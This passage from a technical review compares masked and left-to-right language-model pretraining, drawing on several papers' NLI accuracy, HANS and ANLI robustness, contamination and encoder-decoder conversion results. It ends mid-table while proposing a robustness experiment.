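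Some of the perturbations also change the right answer. A premise without its nouns may no longer entail anything, so it isn't clear that a robust model should keep the original label.

### How Neerudu and colleagues compared representations

Neerudu and colleagues claim that GPT-2's representations, meaning the vectors inside the model, are more robust, and not just its answers. They used two measures of similarity between representations. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), they averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, which gave one vector per sentence at each layer. They then compared the pretrained model with its fine-tuned version:

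CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)), with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

X contains the sentence vectors from one model and Y contains those from the other. K is a table of the similarities between each pair of sentences in the first model, and L is the same table for the second. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) centres both tables, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the sentences in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

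The other measure, similarity through inverted representations (STIR), tests whether two models ignore the same differences. For each sentence, a program finds another sentence with a very similar vector in one model. It then uses CKA to check whether the two sentences' vectors are also similar in the second model.

Fine-tuning changed the last layers most in all three models. GPT-2's CKA values were mostly higher than BERT's, although its last layers changed more. Both measures compared representations of ordinary text before and after fine-tuning, so they show how far fine-tuning moved the representations, not how far a typo moves them. Measuring the effect of typos would require calculating CKA between clean and perturbed sentences in the same fine-tuned model.

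In the CKA results, BERT and GPT-2 changed least on RTE and WNLI, two of the smallest datasets. So GPT-2 probably learned little from RTE's 2,500 training pairs, which would explain its low clean accuracy there.

Neerudu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each layer and recorded where perturbed text lowered accuracy most. Accuracy fell most in BERT's later layers, while in GPT-2 the early layers were affected too. The analysis identifies the three worst-affected layers within each model but doesn't compare the size of the drop between models.

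### Fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters

GPT-2's clean scores are weak, so how large does a left-to-right model have to be to match a masked one? Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, including some at least nine times the size of that GPT-2 model. Ten of the 19 were pretrained with CLM: four versions of GPT-2 and six of OPT, an open family of models from Meta. The others are two versions of RoBERTa, two of DeBERTaV3 and five of T5. The paper lists DeBERTaV3 as a masked model, but it was pretrained with replaced-token detection (RTD).

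The next table gives clean accuracy on SNLI for some of these models after fine-tuning on SNLI.

| Model | Objective | Parameters | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | CLM | 354 million | 88.7 |
| GPT-2-Large | CLM | 774 million | 89.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | CLM | 6.7 billion | 90.4 |
| OPT-13B | CLM | 12.8 billion | 91.4 |
| RoBERTa-Base | MLM | 124 million | 90.4 |
| RoBERTa-Large | MLM | 355 million | 91.6 |
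| DeBERTaV3-Large | RTD | 435 million | 92.2 |
| T5-Small | Restoring text, labelled tasks | 60 million | 88.4 |
| T5-3B | Restoring text, labelled tasks | 2.8 billion | 92.2 |
| T5-11B | Restoring text, labelled tasks | 11.3 billion | 92.1 |

RoBERTa-Base matches the clean accuracy of OPT-6.7B, which has 54 times as many parameters, and RoBERTa-Large matches that of OPT-13B. When fine-tuned for classification, a left-to-right model therefore seems to need far more parameters than a masked one to reach the same clean accuracy. The reason could be the pretraining objective or the decoder architecture that comes with it.

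But two models with the same objective can also differ widely in accuracy. The smallest GPT-2 scores 81.7% on MNLI and the smallest OPT scores 74.4%, though both have about 125 million parameters. That gap is larger than any difference between objectives in the matched experiments on replaced-token detection.

Gupta and colleagues' results on hard sets again show that the absolute drop in accuracy can make a weak model look more robust than it is. For each pair of training and test sets, they report the model that did best on the test set relative to its clean accuracy.

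| Trained on | Tested on | Best model by this measure | Objective | Clean | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap | DeBERTaV3-Base | RTD | 89.7 | 98.5 |
| MNLI | HANS, subsequence | OPT-125M | CLM | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| MNLI | HANS, constituent | OPT-350M | CLM | 81.8 | 62.9 |
| MNLI | Dialogue NLI | GPT-2 | CLM | 81.7 | 66.9 |
| SNLI | HANS, subsequence | T5-3B | Restoring text, labelled tasks | 92.2 | 70.3 |
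| SNLI | HANS, constituent | DeBERTaV3-Large | RTD | 92.2 | 71.2 |

OPT-125M loses the fewest points on the subsequence examples, but its accuracy of 56.1% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The small causal models have the smallest drops mainly because their accuracy was lower to begin with.

DeBERTaV3-Base's 98.5% on lexical overlap is more impressive, because its clean accuracy is also high. This is weak evidence that replaced-token detection goes together with less reliance on word overlap, although DeBERTaV3 also has its own attention mechanism. The other two heuristics remain hard for all the models. Among those with at least 85% clean accuracy, the best score is 71.2% on constituents and 70.3% on subsequences. Gupta and colleagues also list a best score of 98.9% for all of HANS, but this must be a mistake or refer to the overlap part alone, because the three parts are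 equally large and the average can't exceed 80.1%.

On ANLI, the best models reach 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% in the three rounds. The clean accuracy reported with these scores matches that of T5-11B fine-tuned on SNLI alone. Without ANLI training data, RoBERTa-Large scored only 22.1% in round 3, though it was at a disadvantage because it was the adversary model. Scale helps, but the model in this example isn't purely left-to-right.

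Training data made a difference too. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality NLI dataset, where its clean accuracy was 78.3%. The fine-tuned model showed no serious drop on any part of HANS or on the hard part of SNLI.

Gupta and colleagues' remaining tests cover other tasks or can't rank the objectives. CheckLists are collections of simple tests of one skill each, such as handling negation or synonyms. In detecting duplicate questions, all 19 fine-tuned models had more than 89% clean accuracy, but OPT-125M passed only 51% of the CheckList examples. Two left-to-right models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and its descendant Tülu 2, did no better on this task than T5-11B. In contrast sets, experts make small edits that change the right answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. Gupta and colleagues tested a few prompted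 models on these sets, not the 19 fine-tuned ones, and didn't include NLI.

The word-substitution attacks included all 19 models on MNLI. But when one of the researchers checked 100 examples that TextFooler had altered, 35% were incomprehensible or impossible to label clearly. For DeepWordBug, which changes characters, the share was 17%. Differences between models under such attacks therefore partly reflect how each model handles examples with no clear correct label.

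### Llama 2 and the word-overlap shortcut

A larger left-to-right model can still learn the shortcut that HANS was designed to expose in models of BERT's generation. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, with an added classifier that uses the last token's vector.

They wanted to know whether training on text written by a similar model would strengthen the shortcut. The experiment went as follows:

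1. Fine-tune Llama 2 as a classifier on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, or leave it untrained.
2. Fine-tune a second Llama 2 to write new premise-hypothesis pairs for a given label.
3. Train the classifier further on up to 73,080 pairs, which are either original MNLI pairs, generated pairs or a biased selection of generated pairs.
4. Test it on MNLI and HANS.

In the biased selection, a hypothesis was entailed exactly when all its words appeared in its premise. Accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap examples fell towards zero during training on this selection. CLM pretraining on huge amounts of text therefore doesn't stop a model from adopting the shortcut when it fits the labelled data. This may not be a weakness of CLM, because any model would do well on such data by following the shortcut.

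Ordinary generated pairs did less harm. Zhang and Pavlick had expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS, but saw this clearly only in the classifier that started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. Original MNLI data usually helped HANS accuracy more, or hurt it less, than generated data did. The two kinds of data were about equally biased. Among pairs with complete overlap, 90% of the originals and 92% of the generated ones were entailments.

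Some of this variation may be due to chance. HANS scores vary greatly between runs of the same BERT model, and nothing suggests that Llama 2's scores are more stable. The experiment also lacks a masked model trained in the same way, so it can't show whether Llama 2 relies on overlap more or less than an encoder would.

### Deduction with familiar and unfamiliar words

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M et al., 2025) directly compares encoders and decoders on a task closely related to NLI. The models get a list of facts and rules and must decide whether a conclusion follows. For example, a model might be told that Batman is kind and generous, that anyone kind and generous is helpful, and that anyone helpful is friendly. The conclusion "Batman is friendly" follows in two steps, so the example has a depth of two.

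They fine-tuned models on 40,000 examples with depths from 0 to 7, then tested them on depths up to 11. A second test set replaced the descriptive words with strings of random characters, such as "a#d}" for "kind". The logic stays the same, but the model can't rely on what it learned about the words.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen valid conclusion than to an invalid one, so a model that scores at random would get 0.5.

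| Model | Type | Natural wording | Random strings | AUC, natural | AUC, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | Encoder | 71 | 61 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| BART-Base, fine-tuned | Encoder-decoder | 74 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-Base, fine-tuned | Encoder-decoder | 76 | 54 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Decoder | 73 | 53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | Decoder | 65 | 61 | – | – |
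| GPT-4.1, prompted | Assumed decoder | 64 | 65 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | Assumed decoder | 93 | 65 | – | – |
| GPT-5, prompted | Assumed decoder | 100 | 100 | – | – |

With natural wording, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy falls from about 90% on the shortest reasoning chains to 50% on the longest, or roughly 3.5 points per step. With random strings, it falls by about 11 points per step over the first four depths. Qwen3 drops to chance at depth 3, Flan-T5 at depth 4 and BERT only at depth 7. BERT is therefore the most robust to unfamiliar words, although it has less than a tenth of Qwen3's parameters.

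Roy and colleagues credit the encoder, which can combine all facts and rules at once, whereas a decoder has to process them in the order given. This is plausible, especially if a rule comes before the facts it needs. But masked pretraining is an equally good explanation, since BERT differs from Qwen3 in both architecture and pretraining objective. BART and Flan-T5 also have encoders, and they do little better than Qwen3 on random strings.

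The AUC values are hard to reconcile with this account. Fine-tuned Qwen3 is 73% accurate on natural wording but has an AUC of 0.50, which would mean that its scores contain no information about the answer. This combination is possible only if one label is much more common than the other or if something went wrong in extracting the scores. On random strings, its AUC is the same as BERT's.

Some accuracies may also depend on how Roy and colleagues treated missing answers. They repeated a failed call up to five times and then recorded a 0, the label for a conclusion that doesn't follow. On random strings, Qwen3 without fine-tuning gave a usable label only 17.7% of the time but scored 61%, so much of that score may come from the default 0.

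GPT-5's perfect score is the clearest evidence that a decoder can do this kind of reasoning, if GPT-5 is a decoder. Roy and colleagues assume that models with undisclosed architectures are. GPT-5 also reasons at length before it answers, so it can revisit the facts and rules. It took about 91 hours to complete a test set that BERT finished in 10 minutes. Claude Opus 4.1 also reasons before it answers, but its accuracy fell by 28 points when the words were unfamiliar.

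### Prompted models on inference datasets

Most people now use large language models by prompting them, without fine-tuning. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models. Each prompt contained a premise, a hypothesis and the possible labels, sometimes preceded by up to 15 solved examples. They summed the log-probabilities of each label's tokens and chose the label with the highest total, so no answer was lost to bad formatting.

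| Model | Parameters | Best number of examples | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1 | 68.9 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 10 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 billion | 15 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 15 | 80.9 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 110 million | – | 84.6 |
| DeBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | about 400 million | – | 91.1 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 11 billion | – | 92.2 |

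None of the five prompted models matches the smaller BERT of 2018, even though each score is for the prompt that worked best on the evaluation data. Fine-tuning on nearly 400,000 labelled pairs is a large advantage, partly because it teaches a model where MNLI's annotators drew the line between neutral and the other two labels. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are small by current standards, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

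Dikaios and colleagues measured only clean accuracy. They note that developers now use broader tests such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and rarely publish results on NLI datasets. Recent scores on ANLI, HANS and AdvGLUE are scarce for the same reason. On round 3 of ANLI, Google's PaLM still scores well above the best fine-tuned model in Gupta and colleagues' study, but PaLM dates from 2022. Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B. Its accuracy was below 70% on ordinary NLI data, and it failed on most of the challenge sets.

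ANLI and HANS may no longer be difficult for the best models. GPT-5's result on deduction suggests that a current model could do very well on HANS, whose sentences are much shorter and simpler. But a high score on HANS would now be hard to interpret, because the dataset has been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training data.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test examples or very similar ones. It was a minor concern for BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia before most of these tests existed. Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and any large collection of web text may include copies of old NLI datasets with their labels.

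Llama 3.1's scores are difficult to interpret. Given one solved example, it reached 87.1% on SciTail, an inference dataset based on science exams. It beat Gemma 2 there but scored 12 points lower than Gemma 2 on MNLI. Dikaios and colleagues couldn't tell whether Llama 3.1 has better scientific knowledge, was trained on similar tasks or was trained on the test data itself. They removed their own solved examples from the evaluation data, but nobody outside the developer can remove the examples a model was pretrained on.

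Sometimes the overlap between training data and test tasks is deliberate and documented. The instruction data for Flan-T5 include the training sets of nearly all the tasks on which Gupta and colleagues tested it with contrast sets. It answered more consistently than Llama 2 and Tülu 2, but the overlap makes the comparison hardly fair. Gupta and colleagues chose Mistral-7B for their prompting experiments partly because its instruction data reportedly leave out the standard collections of such tasks.

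Contamination can bias a robustness score in either direction. If a model has memorised MNLI's ordinary test pairs, its clean accuracy is inflated and its drop on a new hard set looks larger than it should, whereas memorising the hard set makes the drop look smaller. AdvGLUE is a mixed case because many of its examples are altered versions of public GLUE examples. A model that has memorised the original pair might still give the right label after a few words are changed, without being robust.

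How easily researchers can replace a contaminated test depends on how they built it. A program can fill HANS's templates with new words in seconds, although a model may have learned the templates. AdvGLUE would need new source sentences and another round of human checks. ANLI would take the most work to replace, because people have to write every hypothesis, and they would probably write different ones against a current model. Roy and colleagues avoided much of the problem by generating their test sets from scratch. Claude Opus 4.1's lower score on random strings is therefore unlikely to come from memorising the natural version and more likely reflects its reliance on familiar words.

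### Changes that came with larger models

Even an uncontaminated score from a current model would be poor evidence about CLM, because much else has changed since BERT, including the amount of training text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 450 times the 33 billion in ELECTRA's text collection, and more text and longer training had already helped RoBERTa.

The objective is no longer always plain next-word prediction. According to Dikaios and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B was trained by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities provide more information per position than the single word that actually follows. Llama 3.2 is a cut-down version of Llama 3.1 that was also trained using larger models. Gemma 2, the most accurate prompted model on MNLI, is therefore a left-to-right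 model that was not trained with ordinary CLM.

Instruction tuning adds labelled examples and human feedback after pretraining. A model may learn what "entailment" means at this stage, in which case its NLI score depends on the choice of instruction data. Instruction tuning isn't limited to models pretrained with CLM, since Flan-T5, which has an encoder, went through similar training.

The prompt alone can change a model's results. With up to five solved examples, Phi-4-Mini gave nearly every MNLI pair the same label, but with 15 it did as well as Gemma 2. The label of a single example can matter just as much. Dikaios and colleagues measured the distance between the mix of predicted labels and the correct mix. For Llama 3.2, the distance was 0.28 after an example of entailment and 0.61 after a neutral one. The maximum on MNLI is about 0.67, which a model reaches by giving every pair the same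 label.

These swings are far larger than the differences between objectives in most matched experiments, which are one to three points. None of the studies includes a masked model with the same size, training text and instruction data as a current left-to-right model, so they can't show how much of a high score comes from left-to-right prediction.

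## Masked and left-to-right models trained on the same data

Two papers from July 2025 compare masked and left-to-right models of the same size trained on the same text, a comparison missing from the studies of large language models. In both, masked language modelling (MLM) leads to higher MNLI accuracy than causal language modelling (CLM). The papers differ on whether a left-to-right model can catch up through further masked training. Neither reports results on HANS, ANLI or perturbed test sets, so this evidence covers only clean accuracy.

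### The 38-model study

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model with causal language modeling (CLM) and four with masked language modeling (MLM), hiding 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the tokens. They trained these 15 models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text in the same order, with the same architecture and learning-rate schedule. They trained another 17 from scratch, either with less training or with CLM followed by MLM, and produced the remaining six by training finished CLM or MLM models further with MLM.

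Each fine-tuning run lasted at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, about 8% of MNLI's training pairs. For every model and dataset, the team tried six learning rates with five random seeds each and kept the rate that did best on held-out data. All models, even those pretrained with CLM, used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so every token could attend to the whole input. The classifier received the average of all token vectors.

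The table gives MNLI accuracy, with 40% masking for the MLM models. The last three columns show MLM's lead, in points, on MNLI, QQP (recognising duplicate questions) and SST-2 (judging the sentiment of a single sentence).

| Parameters | MLM, MNLI | CLM, MNLI | Lead on MNLI | Lead on QQP | Lead on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 78.7 | 74.6 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 610 million | 82.6 | 75.5 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
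| 1 billion | 84.4 | 71.9 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the MLM lead grows from 2.1 points in the smallest models to 5.6 in the largest. All of this growth comes from the two tasks about pairs of texts. On the single-sentence task, the objective makes almost no difference at any size.

One possible reason is that a CLM model has no practice at using later tokens before fine-tuning starts. Judging the sentiment of one sentence may not require much use of later tokens, but on MNLI a model with bidirectional attention can use the hypothesis to interpret the premise, and 1,000 steps may be too few to learn how. The largest CLM model's MNLI score supports this explanation, because it is 3.6 points lower than the 610M model's. A bigger model trained on the same text would normally have learned more about language, so the low score looks like a problem with adapting to the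 new attention pattern. The reading test ReCoRD gives a more extreme example, with the 610M CLM model scoring 0.4 and the MLM model 39.9.

The 12.5-point gap may therefore be due more to brief fine-tuning than to what the models learned from the two objectives. Fine-tuning the same models for longer would show how much of the gap remains.

### CLM's early lead

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the 610M models saved during pretraining. The table gives their MNLI accuracy.

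| Pretraining steps | Tokens processed | MLM | CLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 billion | 45.9 | 51.9 |
| 2,000 | 4.7 billion | 49.4 | 60.5 |
| 5,000 | 12 billion | 56.9 | 66.8 |
| 10,000 | 24 billion | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| 20,000 | 47 billion | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| 40,000 | 95 billion | 81.8 | 75.3 |

CLM is almost ten points ahead after 12 billion tokens but almost four points behind after 24 billion, so someone who stopped at 12 billion would have picked the wrong objective for a longer run.

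CLM probably learns faster at first because it predicts every token, while MLM with 40% masking predicts only the masked 40%. In their ablations of ELECTRA, Clark and colleagues found a similar benefit from learning at every position. But the later scores suggest that using only the left context limits what a CLM model can learn for a task like NLI.

The CLM models were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning. At 610M, their scores varied less across seeds and across rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. This stability could be useful for HANS, where two runs of the same model can differ by many points, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured it on ordinary test data. The advantage disappears on MNLI when each model uses its best learning rate. The 95% confidence interval across seeds is then ±0.2 points for both 610M models, and ±0.4 for CLM and ±0.3 for MLM at 1B.

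### CLM followed by MLM

If CLM learns faster at first but MLM ends up with higher scores, it makes sense to start with CLM and then switch to MLM. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with 610M-parameter models and three training budgets. The table's columns show roughly what share of the training steps used CLM, and the scores are for MNLI.

| Total tokens | 0% (MLM only) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% (CLM only) |
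|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion | 75.2 | 76.3 | 76.2 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| 52 billion | 80.3 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 74.3 |
| 100 billion | 82.6 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 75.5 |

Using CLM for the first quarter of training adds between 1.0 and 1.2 points. The team also reports the same trend at 1B.

The narrow confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in this gain, because they cover only variation between fine-tuning runs. Each setting has a single pretrained model, and the team reused checkpoints between budgets, so the three rows aren't independent experiments. At 1B, the model with 30% masking scored about two points lower on MNLI than those with 20% and 40%. There is no obvious reason for a middle rate to do worse than both of its neighbours, so some of that difference may be chance variation between pretraining runs.

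The gain from starting with CLM also depends on the baseline. All the mixed models in the table used 40% masking, but the best pure MLM model at 610M used 20% and scored 83.1. Compared with that model, the gain is 0.7 points.

### Ettin's paired encoders and decoders

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained their models for much longer. Their Ettin suite has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes. The two models in each pair share the same architecture, data and training recipe. The recipe follows that of ModernBERT, the encoder that Antoun and colleagues compared with DeBERTaV3. The encoder uses MLM with bidirectional attention, and the decoder uses CLM with causal attention. They trained the five smaller pairs on 2 trillion tokens. They trained the largest on about 667 billion because they ran short of computing time.

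They then trained each finished model further on the other objective. In the table below, a "converted decoder" is a decoder with additional masked training, and a "converted encoder" is an encoder with additional CLM training. The scores are for MNLI.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead | Converted decoder | Converted encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
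| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 | 83.9 | 85.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 | 89.0 | 90.5 |

The encoder outperforms the decoder at every size, but by two to four points instead of four to twelve, and its lead doesn't keep growing. Measured in points, the lead is largest at 150M. As a share of the decoder's errors, it rises from 8% at 17M to 26% at 400M, then falls to 19% at 1B. The gap between MLM and CLM therefore doesn't always widen with model size the way it does in the 38-model study.

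Fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Weller and colleagues trained for up to four epochs on MNLI, which gives a decoder much more opportunity to adapt than 1,000 steps do. They reported the best of 160 combinations of settings for each model, so their scores are slightly optimistic, and they gave no measure of variation between seeds.

Training the decoders on 50 billion more tokens with a masked objective barely changed their MNLI scores, and the two largest decoders scored lower than before. The 400M encoder scores 2.3 points higher than the converted 1B decoder, and even the 150M encoder scores 0.2 points higher.

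The 400M encoder and the 1B decoder are more evenly matched than their parameter counts suggest, because the decoder trained on a third as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the encoder used about 15% more compute. Comparing the two 1B models avoids this problem, and the 1B encoder beats the converted decoder by 2.8 points.

### Whether a decoder can become a good encoder

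Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about conversion. They continued training both finished 610M models with MLM, which gave the following MNLI scores.

| Additional MLM training | Started from MLM | Started from CLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 75.5 |
| 4.7 billion tokens | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| 28 billion tokens | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| 52 billion tokens | 83.3 | 84.0 |

After 52 billion tokens, the model converted from left-to-right training to MLM is 0.7 points ahead of one that used MLM throughout. The paper concludes that anyone who wants a strong encoder should start from an existing decoder.

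Weller and colleagues suggest that this result comes from the small training budget. CLM gets more out of limited text, so its advantage might disappear in a model trained on trillions of tokens. This is plausible, but in the 38-model study, starting with CLM helped about as much at 100 billion tokens as at 28 billion.

The two conversions also differed in other ways.

| | 38-model study, 610M | Ettin, up to 400M | Ettin, 1B |
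|---|---|---|---|
| CLM training before conversion | 100 billion tokens | 2 trillion | about 667 billion |
| Masked training afterwards | 52 billion tokens | 50 billion | about 17 billion |
| Masked training relative to CLM training | 52% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Masking rate | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Masked tokens predicted | about 21 billion | about 7.5 billion | about 2.5 billion |
| Compared with | MLM model with equal extra training | Encoder without extra training | Encoder without extra training |
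| Converted model's lead on MNLI | +0.7 | −1.8 to −3.7 | −2.8 |

The smaller Ettin models and the 610M model were converted on almost the same amount of text, but the Ettin models made about a third as many masked predictions because their masking rate was lower. Their conversion was also about twenty times shorter as a proportion of the original training. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a conversion nearer to that proportion, with 4.7 billion tokens, and the converted model was still 4.7 points behind. So a brief conversion wasn't enough in either study.

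Weller and colleagues also used a slightly different prediction task, masked next-token prediction, in which the model predicts a hidden token from the vector at the position before it. In "The doctor was ____ by the actor", the model predicts "paid" from the vector for "was". This keeps the task close to CLM, where the model also predicts the next word from the vector for "was", but it may make the model less like an ordinary encoder.

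The 610M decoder also had more room to improve, since it started at 75.5% and the 400M Ettin decoder started at 88.2%. The 610M decoder's score came after brief fine-tuning with an attention pattern it had never used, and masked training gave it practice with that pattern. Longer fine-tuning alone might have produced some of the 8.5 points that conversion added in the 38-model study.

A fairly simple experiment could show which difference matters. One could convert the 400M Ettin decoder using ordinary MLM with 40% masking for several hundred billion tokens, and give the encoder the same amount of additional training. If the decoder still trailed, the long CLM training would be the most likely cause.

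### The attention pattern and the objective

In both studies, the models differ in both objective and attention pattern during pretraining. A better score for MLM could therefore come from predicting hidden words or from attending to context on both sides of a word. Researchers can change the attention pattern separately for fine-tuning, without pretraining a new model.

Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned the same pretrained weights from Gemma 2, Google's family of left-to-right models, with causal or bidirectional attention. They also varied the pooling method, which is how a model combines its token vectors into one vector for the classifier. It can average all of them, learn a weight for each, or use only the last.

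| Attention and pooling | 2B, MNLI | 2B, RTE | 2B, GLUE average | 9B, MNLI | 9B, RTE | 9B, GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, average | 89.8 | 61.0 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| Causal, learned weights | 90.5 | 69.3 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Causal, last token | 90.6 | 86.6 | 88.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| Bidirectional, best pooling | 91.1 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 90.9 |

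Suganthan and colleagues describe the improvement from bidirectional attention as dramatic, which is true if the causal model averages its token vectors, including those for the premise, which contain no information about the hypothesis. Using only the last token's vector removes most of the difference. Bidirectional attention then adds 0.5 points on MNLI for the 2B model and 0.4 for the 9B model. On RTE, the 2B model answers two more of the 277 examples correctly.

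These gains are much smaller than the lead of two to four points that Ettin's encoders have over its decoders. This suggests that the attention pattern during fine-tuning explains only a small part of that lead, although the Gemma models are larger and might depend on it less. It can't explain any of the gap in the 38-model study, where every model was fine-tuned with bidirectional attention. The remaining explanations are the combined effect of the objective and attention pattern during pretraining, and how well a model adapts when its attention pattern changes.

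The Gemma results also suggest testing the 38-model study's CLM models with causal attention and the last token's vector. In the study, these models had to learn both bidirectional attention and a new task within 1,000 steps. They might have scored higher if they had kept the causal attention from pretraining.

Ettin's converted models provide further evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. The converted encoders finished with CLM, as the ordinary decoders did, but score 0.6 to 2.2 points higher on MNLI at every size. They had 50 billion tokens of extra training (about 17 billion at the 1B size), but the converted decoders had the same amount and gained almost nothing. The encoders most likely kept something useful from their masked pretraining.

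No experiment in these papers shows whether that "something" comes from the objective or from bidirectional attention. A model with causal attention could learn to fill in masked words using only the words to the left of each gap. Comparing it with an ordinary MLM model would isolate the effect of attention, and comparing it with a CLM model would come close to isolating the effect of masking. The fourth combination, next-word prediction with bidirectional attention, isn't possible because the model could copy the next word from its input.

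Suganthan and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved accuracy on small datasets. A dropout rate of 10% raised the 2B model's RTE score from 78.3% to 87.3% and left its MNLI score about the same (91.1%, compared with 91.3% without dropout). They write that dropout makes their models more robust, but these scores come from ordinary test data and aren't evidence of robustness to altered or adversarial text.

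### A temporary switch to CLM

Touchent and de la Clergerie also studied the lasting effect of an earlier objective in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (May 2026). In continued pretraining, researchers adapt an existing encoder to a new field by training it on text from that field, usually with MLM. Touchent and de la Clergerie switched to CLM for most of this training, then returned to MLM for a period a tenth as long. Their baseline used MLM throughout, with the same data and compute.

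The models started as ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT, and were then trained on biomedical text. The table gives their average F1 scores on tasks such as classifying clinical documents and finding disease names.

| Model | Tokens in the main phase | MLM throughout | Temporary CLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150M | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350M | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 |
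| English, 150M | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| English, 150M | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350M | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The gains are larger in French than in English. The smaller French model improved on all eight tasks, while each English model improved on seven of eleven. Touchent and de la Clergerie think the difference arises because ModernCamemBERT had been trained on general web text without biomedical sources, while ModernBERT had probably already been trained on scientific papers.

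To find out where the improvement comes from, they repeated the French experiment with some of the model's 22 layers frozen, so that those layers' parameters couldn't change. With the first eight layers frozen during the CLM phase, the score fell from 61.6 to 59.3, close to the MLM baseline of 58.9. The score fell only to 61.2 when they froze the seven middle layers instead, or when they froze the first eight only after the return to MLM. CLM thus seems to help by changing the early layers, and the later masked training doesn't undo those changes.

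They confirmed this with centred kernel alignment, the similarity measure that Neerudu and colleagues used on GPT-2. In the first eight layers, the model with the CLM phase differed from the MLM model 5 to 44 times as much as two MLM models with different random seeds differed. In the middle and later layers, changing the objective made no more difference than changing the seed.

These models had already gone through long masked pretraining, so a short return to MLM was enough to restore what CLM had disturbed. This doesn't show that a decoder can be converted as easily, because a decoder has no earlier masked training to restore. In the 38-model study, a decoder was still well behind after a masked phase of about 5%.

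These results have limited relevance to NLI because the tests include no inference task, no model has more than 350 million parameters, and all the text is biomedical. Touchent and de la Clergerie also didn't test how the changed early layers respond to typos. This would be interesting to know because those layers are the first to process the unfamiliar tokens that a typo creates.

### The missing robustness experiment

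Ettin includes some tests that are harder to solve with simple clues. On WinoGender, a model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and guessing gives 50%. The 400M encoder scored 70.3% and the decoder 55.3%, and at 1B the scores were 68.2% and 56.7%. On WinoGrande, which Ravishankar and colleagues also used, the encoder's lead was only 2.1 points at 400M and 0.5 at 1B. Neither test involved fine-tuning, and encoders and decoders produce their answers in different ways, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle hard NLI examples after training on MNLI.

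Both teams have released their models, so the main experiment would require only fine-tuning and testing. A reasonable design would be as follows.

| Part of the experiment | Choice |
|---|---|
| Released models | Ettin encoders and decoders at 150M and 400M; from the 38-model study, the 610M models with MLM, CLM and 25% CLM followed by MLM |
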